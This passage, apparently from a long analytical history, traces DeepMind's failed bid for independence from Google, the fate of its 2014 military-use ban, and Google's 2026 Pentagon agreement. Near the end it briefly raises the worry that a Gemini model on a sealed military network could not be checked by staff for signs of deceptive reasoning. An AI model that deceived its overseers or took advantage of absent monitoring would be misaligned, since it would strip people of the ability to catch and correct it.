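The board would also have had little legal protection while Alphabet held all the shares. Britain's Companies Act lets a majority of shareholders remove a director, whatever the company has promised that director. There are ways round this, such as giving certain shares extra votes on a proposed dismissal, but Alphabet would have had to agree to that too. Without such a safeguard, Alphabet could have replaced any directors who overruled it.

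Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected in November 2016. He had been telling the public that year that Google was moving from a "mobile-first" world to an "AI-first" one. He could hardly rebuild Google's products around AI if DeepMind and outsiders held six of the nine votes over its best laboratory. Larry Page was still chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He got on well with Hassabis and trusted him, so the founders may have thought they already had the approval they needed.

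### The plan to walk away

The founders also prepared to leave. According to Mallaby, they hoped to raise $5 billion for a DeepMind outside Google, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion. This was the only plan that did not need Google's consent. It would have given power to the founders and their backers, so the backers' power would also have needed limits.

If DeepMind had kept losing money at its 2017 rate, without income from other Alphabet companies, $5 billion would have lasted between 11 and 12 years, and Hoffman's $1 billion a little over two. Hodson reports that the company lost £282 million in 2017, after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million. Without that income the loss would have been £336 million, or about $430 million at the exchange rate of the time. But costs were rising fast, and the loss had reached £477 million by 2019, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong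 bid to win more independence from Google*, techyes' copy of a report in The Verge.

A pledge may also not be paid in full. OpenAI announced commitments of $1 billion in 2015, but later said that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Hoffman had a conflict of interest too. He was already funding OpenAI, and in March 2017 he joined the board of Microsoft, which had bought LinkedIn and competed with Google in AI. Even so, he may simply have wanted more than one careful laboratory to exist.

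The larger problem was that Google owned DeepMind outright, including its code and unpublished research, and controlled the staff's employment contracts. Scientists who left could use what they remembered and what DeepMind had published, but they would have to rebuild the rest and buy their own computers. A new company that recruited DeepMind's staff in bulk could also expect a legal challenge from Google.

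Leaving would have been expensive for the founders, because they and the early employees had to stay for several years to collect all their money from the sale. Hodson thought Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million. By early 2019 the waiting period was nearly over, but one source close to the company told Hodson that Alphabet had then pushed the founders' date back by two years.

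Google could still lose the people it had paid for. Many of them felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google. If he left and a few hundred researchers followed, Google would keep the code but lose most of the people who knew how to improve it. It was better for Google to have them working in a semi-detached laboratory than at Facebook or Apple. Olson told the podcast Keen On America in 2024 that large technology companies had offered DeepMind's engineers two or three times their salaries before the sale.

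A similar threat worked at OpenAI. When its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, almost all the staff threatened to join Microsoft, and the board took him back within five days. Microsoft had money and computers ready for them and rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. DeepMind's founders had been promised a fifth of the money they wanted and had no rights to the company's technology, which made their threat much less believable.

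Delay also suited Google. While the talks continued, it kept the scientists and could use their work, as long as it didn't refuse them so bluntly that they left. This may help explain why the talks lasted six years. Google may still have been negotiating in good faith, since there is some evidence that it came close to letting DeepMind go.

### The global interest company

Under the most radical design, DeepMind would have had no owner. The founders wanted to turn it into a company limited by guarantee, a form many British charities use. Such a company has no shares, and its members promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails. In a charity, the members can't take profits. DeepMind called its version a global interest company, which would have a duty to its charter rather than to investors.

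The name "global interest company" resembles "community interest company", a British legal form for social enterprises. A public regulator oversees these companies and can step in if directors misuse company assets. "Global interest company" was DeepMind's own label, so the founders would have had to design any similar check themselves.

Removing the shareholder solved the legal problem with the 3-3-3 board, because Alphabet could no longer dismiss the directors. Control then depended on who the members were, since the members of a company limited by guarantee normally appoint its directors. In many charities the directors are the only members, so they choose their own successors and nobody outside can remove them. DeepMind's founders could have put themselves in that position.

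DeepMind's leaders seem to have been confident of gaining independence. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, Hassabis and other leaders told staff that DeepMind planned to break away from Google, according to three people who spoke to Dastin. Olson writes in *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, a summary of her book, that Hassabis even got Google to agree to let DeepMind become something like a non-governmental organisation. This is hard to reconcile with executives calling a spin-off out of the question, but that refusal seems to date from around 2015. They may have changed their minds later, or Google may have agreed only in principle and never signed anything binding.

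Some researchers who left DeepMind for OpenAI believed that a non-profit was a safer place to develop AI than Alphabet. Telling staff about the plan for independence gave others with the same worry a reason to stay, which suited Google as well. But it also made failure worse for Hassabis, who would have to explain it to them.

Google eventually objected to the cost. Singh (2021), summarizing the Wall Street Journal's report in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, writes that a non-profit structure made no financial sense for Google, which had paid for DeepMind and was still covering its losses. The losses for 2017 and 2019 alone came to £759 million, nearly twice the £400 million that Google was said to have paid for the company. Under that structure, Google could not have collected dividends from DeepMind or sold it.

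Google could have asked for a permanent licence to DeepMind's technology in return, which would have preserved much of the commercial value. But the licence would have conflicted with the charter, which could not restrain Google if Google could use everything DeepMind made. If the directors could instead withhold a dangerous system, Google could not count on receiving the technology it was paying for. Both sides would have cared most about this conflict in the case of AGI.

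In December 2015, DeepMind began discussing a financial trading venture with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. It later pursued the idea alone, with more than 20 researchers and engineers. Dastin does not report that the founders meant the venture to pay for independence, but it could have addressed the complaints that DeepMind lost money and had only one customer. The project faded away. DeepMind's revenue for the five years to 2024 was more than $7.8 billion, all of it from other parts of Alphabet.

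Hassabis also tried to raise DeepMind's standing by picking scientific problems big enough to win a Nobel Prize. He won one for AlphaFold, but only three years after the talks had ended.

### Pichai's offer of a split

Mallaby also describes a plan by Pichai to separate DeepMind's research from its applied work and provide $15 billion in funding over ten years. That averages $1.5 billion a year, about four times DeepMind's 2017 loss. The separation had appeal because Google mostly needed the applied work for its products, while the founders mostly wanted to protect the research that might lead to AGI.

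In principle, Google would have controlled what reached its customers and DeepMind would have controlled its own research, but an AI system can start as an experiment and soon become a product. Google's Gemini models are both, and a contract written in 2018 would have needed to say who controlled models like them. The researchers would also have depended on Google for nearly all their money. A ten-year commitment is much safer than an annual budget, but one that began in 2018 would have run out in 2028, the year in Legg's forecast. The founders might have had to ask Google for more money just as the safeguards became important.

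A split would also have been riskier for Suleyman than for Hassabis and Legg. Hassabis and Legg cared most about the research, and could have got much of what they wanted. Suleyman ran the applied side, so he stood to lose either his team or his place at DeepMind.

The plan failed in 2018. That November, Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind Health, an important part of the applied work, while the research side still had no legal independence.

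### The loss of Suleyman and Page

Suleyman, the founder who had pressed hardest for outside oversight, left DeepMind's leadership in 2019. Olson told Keen On America that the company hired an independent lawyer to investigate after staff accused him of bullying, and then removed him from management. He went on leave and later became a vice president at Google in California. In 2021 he apologised to those affected and said he had accepted feedback that he drove people too hard and that his management style was at times not constructive, a less serious fault than the complaints alleged.

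Suleyman's removal weakened DeepMind's case for more control. DeepMind lost an advocate who had been arguing for an independent board since before the sale. Its leaders also found it harder to claim that they had better judgement than Google's, which was part of their argument. There is no sign that Google encouraged the complaints to weaken DeepMind's case, and it gave Suleyman a senior job.

In December 2019 Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive and Pichai took over, while continuing to run Google. Olson says that Page had left DeepMind alone because he trusted Hassabis, and that Hassabis lost his link to Alphabet's leadership when Page stepped down. Pichai, who had objected to the 3-3-3 board in 2016, was now in charge of both sides of any new agreement between DeepMind and its parent.

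### Google's outside council

Google made its own attempt to bring in outsiders in 2019, when it named the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which it quickly shut down. The council was to discuss how to apply the company's published AI principles to difficult cases such as facial recognition. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, promised four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. The council was separate from Project Mario and could not overrule anyone.

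The council's eight members included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, were also members. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* reports that objections to James's views on gay and transgender rights led to a resignation and to pressure from employees. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. Its planned subjects included how AI can help authoritarian states and whether Google should do military work, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019).

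Google had chosen people with a wide range of political views, presumably to avoid accusations of hearing only one side. Many of its staff thought that some views should disqualify someone from advising on ethics. Both positions are defensible, but together they make it very hard to fill a board. The independent members of DeepMind's proposed board would have needed the trust of the founders, Alphabet and hundreds of researchers who could easily find work elsewhere.

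Another difficulty was that board members could later take jobs that conflicted with the board's purpose. Burns became director of the CIA in March 2021. DeepMind's founders had made Google promise to keep their technology out of intelligence work, and a board member with his career could have gone from guarding that promise to running an agency that wanted it broken. A board can require members to resign when they take such a job, but they will still know what they learned while serving.

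### Commercial interest or a shortage of directors

In the late 2010s, people who could judge AGI research usually had some connection to a company doing it. Musk and Hoffman had attended the SpaceX meeting and then helped to fund a rival. University experts often had company ties too. Olson notes that the number of academic papers with ties to companies such as Google and Microsoft more than tripled in a decade, and that they made up 66% of the total in 2022. A director with no such ties might know too little to challenge a researcher. Brin also distrusted outsiders' motives, as his objection to the health panel showed.

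Hassabis was wary of outsiders as well. Around 2019, over dinner in Silicon Valley, an OpenAI executive proposed that if either laboratory got close to AGI, it should tell the other, and the two teams should then work together. Four people told Dastin that OpenAI wanted to make sure neither cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to continue alone. He had reasons to be suspicious of a competitor's offer, but the arrangement would have let someone outside Google see how far DeepMind had got.

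These difficulties explain why it was hard to agree on three names for the 3-3-3 board, but not why DeepMind ended up with no independent structure of any kind. Companies that need outside directors usually settle for imperfect ones and manage their conflicts of interest with rules on disclosure, fixed terms and abstention. If names had been the only obstacle, Google could have agreed to the structure and left the seats open during the search. Pichai's split also failed, even though it might not have needed a board of outsiders.

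Google's commercial interest explains more, including the early objection that AI was too strategic, Pichai's resistance once he had committed Google to AI, and the final refusal on financial grounds. It also fits Google's later decision, under pressure from ChatGPT, to merge DeepMind with Google Brain, which Google DeepMind (2023) said would speed up its progress. Google could not have ordered that merger if DeepMind had been an independent non-profit.

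The shortage of directors still mattered, because it gave Google a respectable reason to hesitate. The founders were asking a public company to hand its most promising technology to unnamed directors or to the founders themselves. Even an executive who cared a great deal about safety could have refused. A ready list of qualified and disinterested directors would have made the refusal harder to defend, but Google would probably still have refused because of the money at stake.

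### The end of the talks

In April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that negotiations for a more autonomous structure had ended. Olson reported this in The Wall Street Journal on 21 May. The founders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. DeepMind responded that it had "explored different structures within the Alphabet group" over the years and was proud to have "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. The statement did not mention the plans that would have taken DeepMind outside the group.

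Hassabis also told staff that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Olson identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board, which examined new projects and products company-wide. DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Suleyman was already a member, but as a Google executive.

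Under the 3-3-3 plan, Alphabet's appointees would have held a third of the seats. Google's executives held most of the seats on the council, and press accounts of the report named no member from outside Alphabet. The council could still have stopped a dangerous project, and senior executives have the authority to enforce that decision. But the job of most members judging whether Google should use a DeepMind system would be to make Google succeed. techyes notes that the Journal's report did not mention what became of the ethics board that Google promised in 2014.

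## The military ban and the founders' influence after 2018

The founders never got the independent structure they had sought for six years. Their other condition in the 2014 sale, a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology, looked easier to keep because it only required Google not to do something. The first big public argument over military AI at Google began outside DeepMind.

### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

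Google supplied some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google said it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June Pichai published principles for all the company's AI.

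Google's *AI Principles* listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. A looser entry covered technology likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

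Pichai wrote that Google would still do other work for governments and armed forces, such as training, cybersecurity and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). The principles covered far more of Google than DeepMind's ban did, but they prohibited much less. If an air force had used DeepMind's software to plan its training, Google would have broken the 2014 ban without violating the 2018 principles.

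TIME reported in August 2024 that DeepMind's ethics board met only once and that Google soon replaced it with the principles, though almost three years passed between the SpaceX meeting and Pichai's announcement. If the principles did replace the board, DeepMind was worse off, because it had negotiated its own conditions with a buyer and now relied on a policy that Google's management had written and could rewrite. The policy did have some force at first. Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018 because of the policy, according to Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

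### The pledge on autonomous weapons

On 18 July, six weeks after Pichai's announcement, the Future of Life Institute (2018) said that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and The Next Web (2018) named Legg, Suleyman and Hassabis among the individual signatories. Jeff Dean, the Google engineer who had read DeepMind's code before the sale, also signed.

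The signers promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. That is only a small part of what the 2014 ban covered. But it was a personal promise, so Google could not release Hassabis from it by changing company policy.

Nobody could enforce the pledge, and "support" is a vague word. It is unclear whether a researcher who improves a general-purpose model is supporting a weapon that an army later builds with it. This ambiguity hardly mattered in 2018, because DeepMind was best known for a program that played Go, but it matters a great deal for a model like Gemini, which can write code, read images and plan.

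### The 2024 staff letter

After DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023, its work became much harder to separate from Google's products. Google Cloud sold DeepMind's technology to governments and militaries, including Israel's defence ministry. In 2021, Israel had signed Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing agreement with Google and Amazon worth about $1.2 billion. One DeepMind employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more".

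In a letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, asked their leaders to do three things:

- investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google Cloud
- cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology
- set up a new governance body to stop military clients from using it in future

Four people told TIME that, three months later, Google had done none of them. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, had answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. She said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service legally bound its cloud customers. Google said Nimbus was not directed at sensitive or classified work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But several employees said that, for privacy reasons, Google could see little of what government customers did, so it might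 not be able to tell whether they were obeying the terms.

In the passages TIME quoted, the staff complained that military contracts went against DeepMind's mission and Google's AI principles. Ibrahim's defence was also close to the wording of the principles. Neither side seems to have treated a ban on all military use as still in force, although such a ban would have been far simpler to appeal to.

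### Hassabis's reasons for the 2025 change

On 4 February 2025, Google revised its principles in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. The new version no longer contained the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance.

That April, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military use for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he replied. He said the world had become much more dangerous and nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win, so Google needed to work with governments. He also pointed to open models such as China's DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, which anyone can use for anything. For specially built systems, he wanted Google to work on what it did best, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, which he thought it arguably had a moral duty to help with.

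The argument about open models has some merit. If an army can download a model that is nearly as good, Google's refusal to sell one achieves little. The refusal matters most when Google's model is much better than the open ones, which is also when an army has most reason to buy it. His examples of special work are a weaker defence of the change, because the old principles already allowed both. Pichai had said in 2018 that Google would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, and protecting people from disease does not involve weapons.

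Hassabis also told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", saying Google had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He was partly right, since the 2018 document included that test for harmful technology in general, but Google had banned weapons outright in the same document. After the change, Google could apply the test to weapons too. Alex Turner, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, later objected that people commit to principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them.

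### The 2026 agreement with the Pentagon

In January 2026 the US Department of Defense gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose existing contract barred autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, refused to give up those limits. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and a judge later called the designation illegal retaliation.

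On 27 April, Google signed an agreement that lets the military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Hours earlier, more than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. (Nolan places their letter after the deal, but Turner, who signed the letter, also says it came first.) OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms.

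The word "lawful" excludes less than it might seem to. Turner argued that no law clearly stops the department from building autonomous weapons, and that legislators wrote the surveillance laws before AI could draw conclusions about millions of people from data the government already holds. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he also said that Google affirmed it "can't veto usage" and agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. He added in his essay that the contract's terms on what the military "should not" do with Gemini bind nobody. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

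| Date | Commitment | Whose AI it covered | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | condition of the sale | DeepMind's | military and intelligence use |
| June 2018 | Google's AI principles | all of Google's | weapons meant to injure, some surveillance |
| July 2018 | autonomous weapons pledge | the signers' own work | lethal autonomous weapons |
| February 2025 | revised principles | all of Google's | uses whose benefits don't substantially outweigh the risks |
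| April 2026 | Pentagon agreement | Gemini, on classified networks | unlawful use |

Google has not accepted every military project since 2025. Turner acknowledges that it withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, and concludes that the review can change Google's decisions at least sometimes. But a review works best when the purpose of a contract is obvious. Under an agreement for all lawful uses, Google doesn't learn what each use is, so it has no specific use to review.

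### Alex Turner's resignation

Turner had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years. In January 2026, after federal officers shot and killed two people, he began pressing Google to stop serving immigration agencies. When the Pentagon's demands became public, he turned his efforts to stopping a military deal.

He decided that a petition to Pichai would fail but that a few people Google could hardly replace might succeed. His main hope was Dean, by then Google's chief scientist. About 250 employees signed a private appeal to Dean. In March, Dean publicly backed Anthropic by signing a legal brief, as Turner had encouraged him to do. The New York Times reported that the brief made some officials more wary of relying on Google.

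Turner also used his holiday to write a 25-page framework for military and surveillance contracts. It proposed a seven-seat review body, appointed by the chief scientist, with two seats for Google Cloud. The body could delay a contract by up to ten days, and its advice would not bind Pichai. Any decision to overrule it would appear in a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff. The body would have been far weaker than the 3-3-3 board, which would have had votes. At lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

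On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis directly, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. By Turner's account they sent him to their own staff, who liked it but expected the evaluation to take months, and then stopped answering. Senior managers had meanwhile assured him that Google would never sign such a deal, but he learned late at night, in a group chat, that it had.

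Nolan reports that Turner resigned in June, citing the deal. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), dated 15 July, also covers the resignation. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, also resigned over the agreement. According to TechRadar, he titled his letter to colleagues "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass". DeepMind staff in London who belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted in May to seek recognition. They wanted to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI, Fortune (2026) reported. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service.

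Turner was describing his own campaign, and he admits that the policy staff may have had a good reason he didn't know about. He also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework, but argues that Google could then have walked away. News reports confirm the agreement, the employees' letter and the legal brief, but the exchanges with Dean, Hassabis and the policy staff come only from his account.

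Turner also connected the agreement to the danger that had worried Legg. Managers had reassured staff that the military would get only "API access", meaning it could send requests to Gemini without possessing the model. Turner guessed that Google would instead install servers inside a sealed military network, because no commander would send classified plans to Google. Google's staff would then be unable to read the model's reasoning for signs of deception, and the military might have nobody trained to do it. Legg's proposal for keeping a very capable system safe depends on people checking its reasoning.

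### Whether the 2014 ban was a contract

In 2015 Hassabis called the ban a term of the acquisition, and ten years later he did not object when Perrigo referred to it as a contract. This is decent evidence that Google made a formal commitment, but it isn't conclusive, since people often let a reporter's wording pass and TIME edited the interview for length. Perrigo also calls the commitment a "pledge" in his introduction, and the 2024 article calls it a "promise".

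Even the ban's scope is uncertain. Hassabis mentioned intelligence, Perrigo mentioned weapons, and the 2024 article refers to "military or surveillance purposes". The wording would determine, for example, whether the ban applied to a civilian spy agency that uses Gemini to translate foreign documents. Without the text, nobody outside the two companies can tell how long the ban was supposed to last or who could waive it.

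The 2023 merger of DeepMind and Google Brain may have mattered more than any of this. A rule about technology "coming out of DeepMind" is workable while DeepMind is a separate laboratory with its own programs, but staff from both groups built Gemini together, on Google's computers. Google could argue that Gemini was a Google product and the old term did not cover it, or that Google DeepMind was a new organisation that had never been a party to the deal.

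The ban probably began as a real term of the sale and stopped having any effect well before Hassabis defended dropping it. Google was selling DeepMind's technology to military customers by 2024, when the principles still prohibited weapons. If the term was binding, Google and DeepMind either agreed to change it or left it unenforced. If it was only an understanding, Google could abandon it more easily. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, calls the outcome "a cautionary tale" because Hassabis had sold the company on the condition that something like this would not happen.

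### The case for a seat at the table

Hassabis no longer thinks the conditions he asked for in 2014 were the right kind of safeguard. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he told Mallaby. He expected a board to fail "when it came to the crunch", and thought he could do more good by taking part in Google's decisions. Suleyman reached a similar conclusion.

Their experience gives them good grounds for this. The SpaceX group met only once, Google closed the health panel, and OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman but could not prevent his return. A board also sees a project late, usually after other people have decided what the options are. Someone who runs the laboratory can decide which research to fund, whom to hire and when a model is ready, and can raise a worry years before a board would discuss it. Google's executives are also more likely to listen to a colleague they trust than to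 an outsider who can veto their work.

Turner thinks Hassabis has it backwards. He argues that someone with a seat at the table faces the same pressure as a board at the critical moment, but has worse incentives, because that person has shares in the company, friends among its executives and a self-image tied to its success. Outsiders also don't see what that person asked for or gave up. Turner points out that Hassabis came to prefer trust and personal influence only after Pichai had refused him a structure. In his view, the 2026 agreement was the clearest test Google's Gemini project will ever face, and Hassabis's seat produced no binding limit. Kirsch came to the same conclusion in an essay called "Trust is not Governance".

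Hassabis could reply that nobody sees the bad deals he prevents. Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, but says Google's terms were weaker even than OpenAI's, which leaves little room for a worse deal.

Another reason the agreement may be a poor test of influence is that Hassabis may not have opposed it. He had argued publicly for working with governments since early 2025. If he supported the agreement, Google did not overrule him, but his seat could not protect the ban because he had stopped believing in it. Unlike influence, a contract can hold people to a promise after they change their minds.

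Anthropic's refusal fits part of Hassabis's argument, since it depended on its leaders' willingness to stand firm. But Dario Amodei could decide to refuse because he was the chief executive of his own company, whereas Hassabis worked for Pichai. Suleyman's position at Microsoft, which also signed an agreement with the Pentagon, is much like Hassabis's.

### Hassabis becomes chairman

Hassabis's influence within the company depended on keeping his role and on its leaders wanting to listen to him. His position weakened when Larry Page stepped down in 2019, and it changed again on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis gave up the job of chief executive.

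The change had begun at least a year earlier. In June 2025 Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, the additional role of Google's chief AI architect, and Kavukcuoglu prepared to move from London to California. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that he would answer to Pichai as chief AI architect and to Hassabis as chief technology officer. He has reported only to Pichai since August 2026, and DeepMind no longer has a chief executive. As senior vice president, Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and developers.

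Alphabet created the title of chief scientist for Hassabis, according to Euronext, and he still leads the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. In messages to staff, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis said they wanted the change. Pichai wrote that the two had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could give his full attention to "actively shaping the future of AGI". Hassabis wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". He would work with Pichai on strategy and advise Kavukcuoglu, and he said that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and its other leaders "for a while".

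Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and one said Google had been shifting reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, so Google also had a commercial reason to want tighter control. A spokesperson denied that power was moving and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its autonomy in research.

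Hassabis may well have chosen the role, and it could suit his argument. If influence comes from having the trust of the person who decides, he still has regular access to Pichai and now has more time to use it. He has also spent some of that time on a standards body outside Google, which he proposed in July. But he has given up the authority to tell the people building Gemini to wait, which set him apart from an ordinary adviser. He can still advise them to wait, but Kavukcuoglu, who according to Axios wrote to staff about the need for "absolute intention and velocity", reports to Pichai.

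Dean left Google the same day to start a company, with Google as an investor. Turner welcomed his departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, though he noted that no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal. The departure also exposed a weakness in Turner's framework, which relied on the chief scientist to appoint the review body. If Google had adopted the plan in April, Dean would have been gone within four months, and Google would have chosen his successor. Hassabis's point that structures depend on people applies here too, but under the framework Google would have had to give notice before dissolving the body and disclose any outstanding findings against Google.
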